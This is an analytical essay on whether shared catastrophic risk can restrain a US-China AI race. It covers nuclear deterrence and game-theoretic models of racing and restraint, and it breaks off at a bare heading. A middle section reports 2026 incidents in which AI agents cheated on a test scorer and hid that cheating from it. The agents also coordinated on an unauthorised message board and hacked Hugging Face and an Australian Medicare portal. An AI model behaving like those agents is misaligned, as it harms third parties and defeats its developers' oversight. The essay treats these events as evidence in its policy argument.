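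On present evidence, Fearon has the stronger case about submarines and missile defence, because the defender needs only a few surviving weapons and so the attacker must be nearly perfect. But his remedies could themselves be dangerous, since hidden bombs might go missing and missiles that accept no messages after launch could not be called back. Fearon acknowledges that states trying to restore their deterrents might start a costly and risky arms race. Leaders may also act on a threat that does not exist. Mueller stresses, in the same collection, that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

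### If nuclear retaliation survives

If Fearon is right, ordinary deterrence still applies to the most destructive ways one nuclear power could use AI against another. Even with the world's best AI, neither China nor the United States could safely invade the other.

This protection has gaps. No state would launch nuclear missiles over a stolen database, so espionage and smaller cyberattacks would continue. States without nuclear weapons would have to rely on conventional defences or on a nuclear ally's promise to help. Fearon thinks AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. In general, though, he expects better surveillance and firepower to favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. Nuclear weapons also do not stop a government from using AI against its own people. An American victory in the AI race would not stop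 China from doing this either, unless the United States used its advantage to force a change there.

Winning the race would be worth less, because the winner could not disarm or dictate to a nuclear rival. It might still be worth a great deal, and economic gains alone could keep a race going, as in the RAND model that treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. But coming second would no longer threaten a nuclear power's survival, so its government could take fewer risks.

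Agreements would also be more stable if winning the AI race brought a smaller advantage. Aschenbrenner expects cheating to ruin any treaty because a few months' lead would be decisive. If the state that cheated could not eliminate its rival's submarines, that lead would matter much less, and the rival would have time to discover the violation and catch up. The thousands of warheads that allowed the treaties of the 1980s to withstand some cheating would have a similar effect on a treaty on AI.

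The danger of losing control would not shrink to the same extent. Katzke and Futerman argued that an AI strong enough to give its owner a decisive advantage would be correspondingly dangerous if it escaped. A weaker AI could still be dangerous, because it could help spread a deadly disease without having to find any submarines, and the surviving missiles would have no useful target. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. If he is right about nuclear weapons, a government deciding whether to race must weigh a smaller gain against a danger that its missiles do little to reduce.

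## When a shared loss outweighs a private gain

That choice depends on how much a government values victory, how much it fears defeat and disaster, and how much its own racing adds to the danger. Several researchers have built formal models of the race from these quantities. The models differ on whether a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier, mostly because their assumptions differ about what a state can achieve by holding back.

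### A worked illustration

Suppose two equally strong states must each decide, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Each state rates the possible outcomes from 0 to 1. It gives 1 to winning the race and keeping control of the AI, and 0 to a loss of control, which ruins both states. It gives 0.8 to both holding back, which leaves them with roughly what they have now, and s, here 0.2, to defeat by a rival that keeps control of its AI. These numbers are only illustrative.

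A state that races alone loses control with probability p. If both race, they have less time for testing, so the probability of disaster rises to p₂. If they avoid disaster, each wins half the time. The average scores are:

- for a state that races alone: 1 − p
- for a state that holds back while its rival races: (1 − p)s
- for each state if both race: (1 − p₂)(1 + s)/2

Different risks produce different games:

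| Risk with one racer | Risk with two racers | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.48 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.36 | Trust dilemma |
| 30% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.12 | Restraint is always best |

If the risk of a shared loss is 10% when one state races and 20% when both do, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing scores 0.90 instead of 0.80 against a rival that holds back, and 0.48 instead of 0.18 against one that races. If the risks are 30% and 40%, a state does better by holding back when its rival holds back, but by racing when its rival races. If the risk from a mutual race rises to 80%, a state should hold back whatever its rival does, because even probable defeat is slightly better than joining the race.

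The prisoner's dilemma ends once racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint, which happens here when p passes 20%. This threshold depends on how bad disaster is compared with how good victory is. In the illustration, disaster is 0.8 worse than the present situation and victory is 0.2 better, so disaster counts four times as much. If it counted 19 times as much, the threshold would be 5%. A government can therefore prefer mutual restraint even if it thinks disaster is unlikely.

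Fear of defeat affects how much a state must trust its rival, but not the threshold, because a state whose rival holds back cannot be defeated. Suppose the risks are 30% and 40%. Holding back gains 0.10 if the rival also holds back (0.80 against 0.70) and loses 0.22 if the rival races (0.14 against 0.36). Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if the state is at least 0.22/(0.22 + 0.10), or about 69%, confident that its rival will too. If defeat were more bearable and scored 0.5, 50% confidence would be enough. If defeat were as bad as extinction and scored 0, the state would need 75%.

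The required confidence can be much higher near the threshold. With risks of 21% and 31%, the game is still a trust dilemma, but a state needs about 96% confidence because it gains almost nothing from mutual restraint. Calling the race a trust dilemma therefore does not show that states can reach the required confidence.

When a rival is certain to race, a state has reason to hold back only if joining would add a great deal of danger. If one racer creates a 30% risk of disaster, two would have to create a risk above about 77%. If defeat scores 0, a state that holds back gets nothing whether its rival succeeds or fails. Any chance of victory then makes racing the better choice, so no risk short of certain disaster is enough to justify holding back.

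### How much trust is enough

Katzke and Futerman give the following payoffs for their claim that the race is a trust dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

By convention, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff. Read that way, the table does not show a trust dilemma. A player facing a defector would get 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, so cooperation would be best in every case. The table matches the paper's text only if the column player's payoff comes first. A player then gets 0 for cooperating with a defector and 2 for defecting against a cooperator. On this reading, a state should cooperate if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will, because mutual cooperation is worth so much more than any other outcome.

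The other example is much less encouraging. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead, since a 10% chance of ruin is better than a 20% chance. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too.

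Both examples are trust dilemmas, but one requires about 11% confidence and the other over 90%. Katzke and Futerman accept imperfect checks because the required confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens. This holds when the gap widens because racing has become more dangerous. But in the second example, making ruin a thousand times worse would not change the required confidence, because ruin can follow from restraint as well as from racing, and the government would still be comparing a 10% chance of it with a 20% chance.

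They also suggest that two states might trust each other because each knows the other is rational. But in a trust dilemma, a rational state races if it expects its rival to race, so a state can't predict what its rival will do just from knowing that the rival is rational. A binding promise could help by penalizing cheating, but they doubt any realistic penalty would be enough when a state's survival is at stake. They rely instead on inspections, which don't change the payoffs but give each side more reason to trust the other.

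### If the danger comes whatever a state does

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, describe a race in which one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets there first gains A, and the other gains B from adopting the technology later. Two countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance of winning falls from one half to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the catastrophic risk. A country's expected payoffs are:

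| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to the baseline** | (A + B)/2 | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | (A + B)/2 − c |

Ignoring the shared loss c, a country gains (½ − x)(A − B) by accelerating, whatever its rival does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c, and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. For example, if A = 100, B = 20 and x = ¼, the gain is 20, so mutual caution is unstable when c is 10 but stable when c is 30. Even when mutual caution is stable, a country does better by being cautious only if the probability that its rival will also be cautious is greater than the gain divided by c. That threshold is about 67% when c is 30 and 10% when c is 200.

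A worse catastrophe therefore makes cooperation easier in this model, but it never makes caution the best reply to a rival that accelerates. Both countries suffer the full loss as soon as either one accelerates, so the other may as well accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that strategies would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one, as in the illustration above. Because they also assume that a baseline pace leads to AGI without the catastrophic loss, their model is about how quickly to build AGI and cannot show whether a ban would be stable.

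In the repeated version of the game, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. If one country accelerates, the other does the same from the next round onwards. Leaving aside what the countries earn along the way, caution is worthwhile as long as the loss exceeds the gain multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the current round. With a gain of 20 and a loss of 10, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, but the countries can sustain caution over repeated rounds while that chance is below 50%. A country that breaks from caution benefits only if it wins before its rival responds. Restraint would therefore become harder to maintain as AGI approached, and it would not work if countries could not detect acceleration.

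Root is more pessimistic about repetition. The single-round model in Root's RAND paper ends in mutual sabotage, and repeated rounds, destabilising "wonder weapons" and possible preemptive strikes all make competition worse. Adding existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

### The "suicide region"

In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe does not restrain either state. The chance that AI is safe rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. The "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which deploying the AI has a negative expected value but is still better than letting a rival deploy it.

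With the numbers used earlier (a deployment cost of 1, an even chance that the AI is safe, nothing for the loser and a loss of 10 for each state in a catastrophe), the region runs from a prize of 2 to a prize of 12. If each state would lose 100 instead, the region runs from 2 to 102. States deploy whenever the prize is above 2 in both cases, so the worse catastrophe doesn't make them deploy more often, but it turns more of their deployments into bad bets. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends the model to any number of competitors and finds that a winner-takes-all race has such a region whenever the expected damage is above zero. We can therefore infer little about how dangerous a particular race is from the fact that it has one.

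The argument is weakest in its treatment of waiting. Take a prize of 8, which lies inside the region. Deploying is worth −2 on average, and waiting while a rival deploys is worth −5, so deploying looks better. But if both states wait, neither loses anything. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to deploy first. The full set of payoffs is then:

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
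| **Wait** | 0 | −5 |
| **Deploy** | −2 | −3.5 |

This is a trust dilemma, in which a state should wait if it is at least 43% confident that its rival will wait too. If the loss from the catastrophe is 100 instead of 10, the state needs to be only about 3% confident. Once both states can wait, a worse catastrophe makes restraint much easier, which is the opposite of Tan's conclusion.

Tan knows of the RAND model but thinks it describes the time before a race begins, and that only the right-hand column would matter once a race is under way. Some officials may think this way, but each state still needs to find out whether its rival will go ahead. The Lowy Institute's article on the same argument adds that governments would consider guaranteed defeat worse than a probable catastrophe. The formal model does not need that assumption, since a state that loses the race scores 0 if the winner controls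 its own AI, the same as if nobody had built one.

Tan proposes both sharing the prize and penalising unsafe deployment. If the loser received enough of the benefits, neither state would need to hurry. With the numbers above, the loser's share would have to be about 45% to delay deployment until the benefits to both states outweighed the expected damage. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the share would have to be about 49.5%. As with Aschenbrenner's proposed deal, the winner could break its promise to share.

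### If a pause makes both sides safer

A state has much more reason to pause if doing so reduces the danger even while its rival continues. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies such a race between two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firm that is behind adds nothing to the risk, so the leader can reduce the danger by pausing until safety research or its rival catches up.

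Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced, but by 5% if they kept pace with safety research, which moves half as fast as they can. They would give up five percentage points of growth to avoid the danger, so both would be better off slowing down if racing carried an effective risk of disaster above 5% a year.

Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms always race if the risk is low enough. If the risk is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. If the risk is high, perpetual racing is no longer stable, because a leader does better by pausing even if its rival never would. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour restraint. But when the risk is low, the firms may still race even if safety research can almost keep up with them.

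This is the most encouraging of the models, but its players are profit-seeking firms. A firm that falls behind earns less and can catch up later, whereas Aschenbrenner fears that a state that falls behind will be permanently at its rival's mercy. A government with that fear would not pause long enough for its rival to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but they would be much less reassuring if one side could win outright. The firms in the model also know how far safety research has progressed, which no real developer knows with much confidence.

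### When one side is ahead, or thinks it is safer

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which can be stronger than the other. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses, which makes its AI safe but slows its progress. If the states are almost level and care more about winning than about catastrophe, they both race. As the perceived cost of catastrophe rises, the game can become a trust dilemma, and eventually each state prefers to pause whatever the other does.

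When the gap between the states is large, the leader may instead pause while the weaker state races. The leader has a good chance of winning even if it develops AI carefully, while the weaker state can hope to win only by being less careful. In the case Aschenbrenner describes, an American government that paused with a comfortable lead might therefore tempt China to take more risks. Roussel and colleagues find that a pause is easier to sustain if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible.

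The 15% figure is an assumption based on surveys in which AI researchers estimated the chance of very bad outcomes. It does not measure how much of that danger comes from racing. The second assumption is that a pause removes the risk completely, although an AI developed slowly could still escape control. Both assumptions make a pause look more attractive.

A state that considers itself more careful than its rival has a further reason to race. If the loser gets no share of the prize, Tan adds D(π_self − π_rival) to the value of deploying first, where D is the loss from a catastrophe and π is each state's chance of making the AI safe. This term grows with D, so the more such a state fears a catastrophe, the more reason it has to deploy first. For example, if the loss is 100 and the state puts its own chance at 60% and its rival's at 50%, it gains 10 by keeping its rival from deploying. Deployment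 subtracts only 1, so the state would deploy even if the AI itself were worth nothing.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner make a similar case for democracies leading the race. They could be right, since some developers are probably more careful than others. But two rivals can each believe they are the more careful one, and they cannot both be correct. The argument also applies only if somebody is going to deploy the AI. If the rival can be persuaded to hold back, even the more careful state avoids a 40% risk by holding back too.

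*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security by its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Racing follows almost directly from this assumption about what governments want. Safety work slows AI development, so any country that pauses alone becomes less secure by this measure. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries do too little safety work. The measure leaves out the harm from a disaster, so the risk of one gives neither country a reason to slow down. The model may describe a government that thinks only about relative power, but we can't conclude from it that a government worried about its own destruction would behave the same way.

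### More rivals and more information

A race may be dangerous even if nobody is deciding whether to take part. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that somebody will build a powerful AI and models how careful the winner will be. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that it avoids disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams. An enmity of 0.8 corresponds to the score of 0.2 for defeat in the illustration above.

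If capabilities range from 0 to 1, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.8 | 75% | 80% | 79% |

Less hostile teams take fewer risks because losing to another team matters less to them. The danger also falls as capability matters more to winning, since a team then gains less by neglecting safety. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability.

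Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak will neglect safety to have a chance of winning. If every team knows where the others stand, the leader can be careful without risking its lead only if it is far ahead. This complicates proposals for rivals to inspect each other's AI projects.

Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about openness. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The conclusions differ because teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, so learning about a rival can change only how much safety they give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed at any time, so they can also respond to cheating, which discourages it. Openness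 should therefore help two states that have agreed to restrain themselves more than two that are determined to race.

Even with an agreement, monitoring could make a race more dangerous near its end. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while both states are years from success, since each can see that it has time for safety work. But a state that learns its rival is about to win may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence.

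### If the two governments disagree about the danger

Most of these models assume that both sides see the same risks, which Abraham and colleagues list among their model's limitations. In the illustration, suppose one government believes the risks are 10% with one racer and 20% with two, while the other believes they are 30% and 40%. The less worried government races whatever it expects its rival to do. The more worried one would hold back if its rival did. But if it knows what its rival believes, it expects the rival to race, which gives it an expected score of 0.14 from restraint and 0.36 from racing, so it races too. Persuading only one government that the danger is serious would therefore not prevent the race.

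## Whether all states share the danger and recognise it

The prospect of a shared loss can restrain rivals only if an escaped AI would hurt both and both governments believe it would. Whether they would share the harm depends a good deal on its size. Human extinction would spare neither side, but a government might expect a smaller accident to do most of its damage abroad.

### Who would suffer from an accident

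Suppose an AI escapes from an American laboratory and disables payment systems and hospital computers in many countries for a month. Shoppers who pay by phone would have trouble buying things the same day, while people who use cash might manage well. But a country that depends heavily on computers may also have more engineers who can repair them. A poorer country might lose fewer hospital systems but wait much longer to get them back.

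A state's distance from the developer also matters, even though software can easily cross borders. The American government could question the company's engineers and order them to shut the system down, while a foreign government might have to wait for the company to contact it.

The developer's country therefore has less reason to prevent accidents that mostly harm others. In the earlier example, delaying for testing cost $50 billion and half the damage would have fallen at home, so a selfish government would have paid for the delay if it prevented more than $100 billion of total damage. If only a tenth fell at home, the delay would have to prevent more than $500 billion.

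A large enough catastrophe would justify the delay anyway. But in any catastrophe short of extinction, some countries would suffer less than others, just as a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would harm most countries less than it would harm those two. A leader who expected his country to recover first might worry less about the disaster than about losing the race.

### The attack on Hugging Face

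Two incidents in 2026 show how such accidents can begin. Both involved AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found in the agents' records. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

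OpenAI said in its technical report that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and gained full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face told The Record that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets.

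OpenAI took some time to find out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. By its own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

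OpenAI could probably have stopped the agents earlier if it had known what they were doing. It lost control mainly because it wasn't watching them closely enough. That is less frightening than developers being unable to stop an AI even when they try, though the difference would have mattered little to Hugging Face during the attack.

The agents do not seem to have wanted to hurt anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The investigators found that agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. An AI can still do great harm without malice. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity's position to that of ants living in a valley that engineers want to flood for a hydroelectric dam.

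The attack also showed how much a victim's own skills matter. Hugging Face wanted to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked part of the work, so its engineers ran a freely available model on their own machines. A small hospital or a poor country's tax office might not have had anyone who could do that.

The evidence about the agents' behaviour is stronger than the evidence about the damage. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what agents had done and how they had reasoned. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's safeguards or how far the agents had penetrated its systems and Hugging Face's. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the two companies for that information.

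### The breach in Australia

After the attack, OpenAI (2026) worked with outside advisers to check what its agents had done to Hugging Face and other organisations. A wider search of its records revealed an earlier breach in Australia, which Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

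OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research spending on medicine. On 19 June the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and obtained unpublished government data. OpenAI said the data were aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

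OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach was more worrying than the stolen data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, drawing on emails the government later released, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach. It emailed an address for public tip-offs, where staff first saw the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. Hugging Face had noticed its own intruders within days, but the Australian government learned of its intruder only because a foreign company told it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered.

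Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had learned to warn people sooner. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and it spends over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. So a developer does face some consequences for harming others, if only because it hopes to keep its customers and avoid new laws. But this pressure comes after the accident, and a company that finds nothing in its records has nothing to disclose.

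### How far this is from a catastrophe

The two incidents make it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction. AI agents broke into other people's systems without anyone ordering them to. One of the break-ins crossed a national border, and OpenAI noticed neither as it happened. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI. Researchers doubt that better security alone would prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

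Still, neither incident was close to a catastrophe. Neither caused reported injuries or lasting physical damage, and the Australians could end the danger to their website by taking it offline. A catastrophe would probably require an AI that could both survive determined attempts to shut it down and do enormous harm. The agents at Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test. Today's systems are "nowhere close to superintelligent", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*.

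We also can't use the incidents to calculate how likely a catastrophe is. OpenAI's internal agents had fewer safeguards than the models it sells, so the incidents may make its products look more dangerous than they are. But the Australian breach went unnoticed for weeks, so there may well be others that nobody has found. Small accidents could also make a large one less likely if companies respond by improving their safeguards.

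The incidents are weak examples of a common loss. The direct victims were a company and an Australian government agency, so China had no obvious reason to see either attack as its own loss. A Chinese official might see them as American problems, but could also reason that an agent looking for statistics on Chinese hospitals might have broken into a Chinese website, and that Beijing might have waited just as long for an email.

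### What experts estimate

Expert opinion suggests a serious risk but is far from unanimous. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forty percent of the AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such an AI would not necessarily cause a disaster, because its developers might notice the power-seeking and correct it. Roussel and colleagues' 15% figure comes from surveys with more direct questions about very bad outcomes.

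The survey is also old by the standards of the field. Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect AI to match humans at most cognitive work within a decade, and that a few think it already has. An earlier arrival would leave less time to solve the problem of controlling AI, but we can't infer from it how hard that problem is. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

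The same year, many leading researchers, some of them independent of the industry, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It is good evidence that serious people are worried, but it does not include their estimates of how likely extinction is. Two people who put the chance at 1% and 50% could both sign it, yet they would recommend opposite policies in the earlier illustration, where restraint became worthwhile above a 20% risk.

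Some sceptics think a sufficiently intelligent AI might come to share the values that people would hold if they were impartial and fully rational. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an AI that understood those values might not act on them. Fearon, another sceptic, questions how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of it. If the experts in a survey each imagine a different machine, averaging their answers will not produce a reliable estimate.

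Rendall and colleagues answer that something can be hard to conceive of and still be likely. Before modern medicine, few people could have imagined a virus, yet biological warfare is a real danger. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence is improbable because the concept is vague, but not to Fearon's point about policy. Governments that cannot define superintelligence will still find it hard to agree on how dangerous it is or what to avoid building.

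But governments can worry about loss of control without settling the definition of superintelligence. Nobody needed one to see that OpenAI's agents had done something their developers did not intend. The estimates are much less reliable for systems far beyond today's, which are also the ones that could cause a loss for everyone.

### What Chinese officials fear

In 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss the dangers of AI. According to four people who attended, the Chinese delegates dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to American limits on chip exports. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a technology as a trap. He also thought they found the risk of losing control of AI rather abstract and not very relevant to how China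 was using it.

Chinese public discussion has since become more worried. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, headlined "Better slow than sorry". The newspaper said the views were not necessarily its own. Xi Jinping mentioned technological loss of control as a risk in a July speech. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the subject was appearing more often in official documents and that China was watching incidents such as the Hugging Face attack very closely.

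The most detailed official warning came in September, in an article by Chen Yixin, who runs China's Ministry of State Security. According to the Los Angeles Times, Chen warned that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. An American official told the newspaper that the article accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. If so, Chinese leaders might have come to accept the view that their delegates dismissed in Geneva.

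Accounts of what Chen wrote suggest otherwise. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he warned that AI could help hostile forces spread political rumours, hackers attack important computer systems more cheaply, and foreign spies collect secrets more easily. He also complained that Chinese users were leaking data to foreign AI products and that other countries were restricting China's access to technology. These dangers come mostly from people who use AI against China or keep it from China, and hardly at all from an AI that disobeys its makers. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) also finds that he sees the risks mainly as matters of political control, technological independence, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. Chen's earlier list of threats to China, which Trivium China's *China’s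 spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) summarised in April, included great-power competition over technology but had no category for AI that escapes control.

Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times article, shows how Chinese warnings differ from American ones. Chen named American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, as examples of new threats to China's cybersecurity. Chan suggested that Chinese officials worry about things like a fake video of Xi announcing a policy. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, concluded that Beijing was approaching talks on AI safety as a rival, not as a partner in a humanitarian mission.

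The Party's fear of losing power could still make China more careful about loss of control, since a government that wants to supervise everything its citizens read is unlikely to want an AI that nobody can supervise. Chen called for a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and for new laws on developing and using AI. These measures could help China detect an AI that has escaped human control, even if officials designed them to catch dissidents and foreign spies. It is less clear that they would lead to cooperation. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, accepts that the Party would dislike an uncontrollable AI, but thinks it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wants to negotiate, particularly while it believes it is behind in AI.

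### What American officials fear

American policy has been less consistent. The Biden administration raised the danger of runaway AI in Geneva, but Sullivan says the incoming Trump administration did not seem particularly interested in continuing the talks. Alarm over Mythos in the spring of 2026 revived that interest, and that summer, parts of the administration came to support a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced models. Much of the alarm, however, was about what people might do with Mythos.

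By September, President Trump was calling concern about AI's dangers a "hoax" and saying that the only protection the country needed was a strong and smart president. He repeatedly refused to slow AI development, saying regulation would help China. His advisers disagreed about whether to negotiate with Beijing, and senior officials doubted that anyone could verify an agreement. Yet later that month the two governments agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, VOA reports.

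These statements are weak evidence of what leaders believe. The Chinese delegates in Geneva wanted chips, so they had reason to play down a danger that might justify export controls. Trump was defending data centres against domestic critics. A government that gave up some progress in AI to reduce the danger would reveal more about its beliefs than these statements do.

If their statements are sincere, the two governments fairly clearly share one fear, that AI could attack computer systems their countries depend on. Such an attack could come from an enemy or a runaway AI, so both governments have reason to improve their defences and to learn quickly which is responsible. Chan told VOA that the new channel would probably focus on serious harm, such as an AI accidentally launching a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

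They disagree much more about remedies. Amodei wants restrictions on chip sales, and Chen counts such restrictions among the dangers facing China. China's Foreign Ministry said that "threat narratives" about its AI industry would make it harder to regulate AI together. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, has argued that nobody can "do safety from second place". If both sides believed that, they would still race even though they agreed that safety matters.

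Countries other than the United States and China may have more reason to want restraint, because an accident could harm them and they have little chance of winning the race. Australia was one of 22 countries that called for global oversight of AI on 21 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). But these countries cannot restrain the American and Chinese companies that build the most advanced systems unless Washington and Beijing cooperate.

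### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Many Americans who oppose slowing down assume that China is trying to build superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe it, and others may be exaggerating the Chinese threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would benefit from lighter regulation.

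People who profit from a claim can still be right, so China's behaviour is better evidence than their motives. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and strict technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they think China is not obviously talking or acting as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. China's national AI plan is mostly about using the technology widely. It covers science, industry, consumer products, public services, government and international cooperation (Cowhig, 2026, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). Chinese companies also have much less money. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, said in May 2026 that OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion, while leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion each.

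Some evidence points the other way. If Chinese actors have been copying American models, as the White House alleges, someone in China wants similar capabilities. In Cowhig's translation, Chen calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition" and urges a leap in China's abilities across the whole field. The national plan includes automated research, which could help China build much more powerful AI even if officials mainly want better factories and medicines. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

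There is strong evidence that China is competing hard in AI, but only fairly weak evidence that it is racing to superintelligence. Sheehan says some Americans suspect that China's interest in practical uses is a cover for a secret programme hidden in the mountains. Public statements can't rule this out, but a very large programme would need many advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and some of China's best researchers, and their absence from other work would be hard to conceal completely.

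Even so, China might not hold back if superintelligence seemed close. Chinese leaders who thought superintelligence was distant and theoretical would have little reason to race towards it or to fear losing control of it. If the Hugging Face attack, or something worse, persuaded them that much more powerful systems were coming, they would have more reason both to fear an accident and to want such a system before the Americans had one.

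## Whether shared danger has made rivals cooperate

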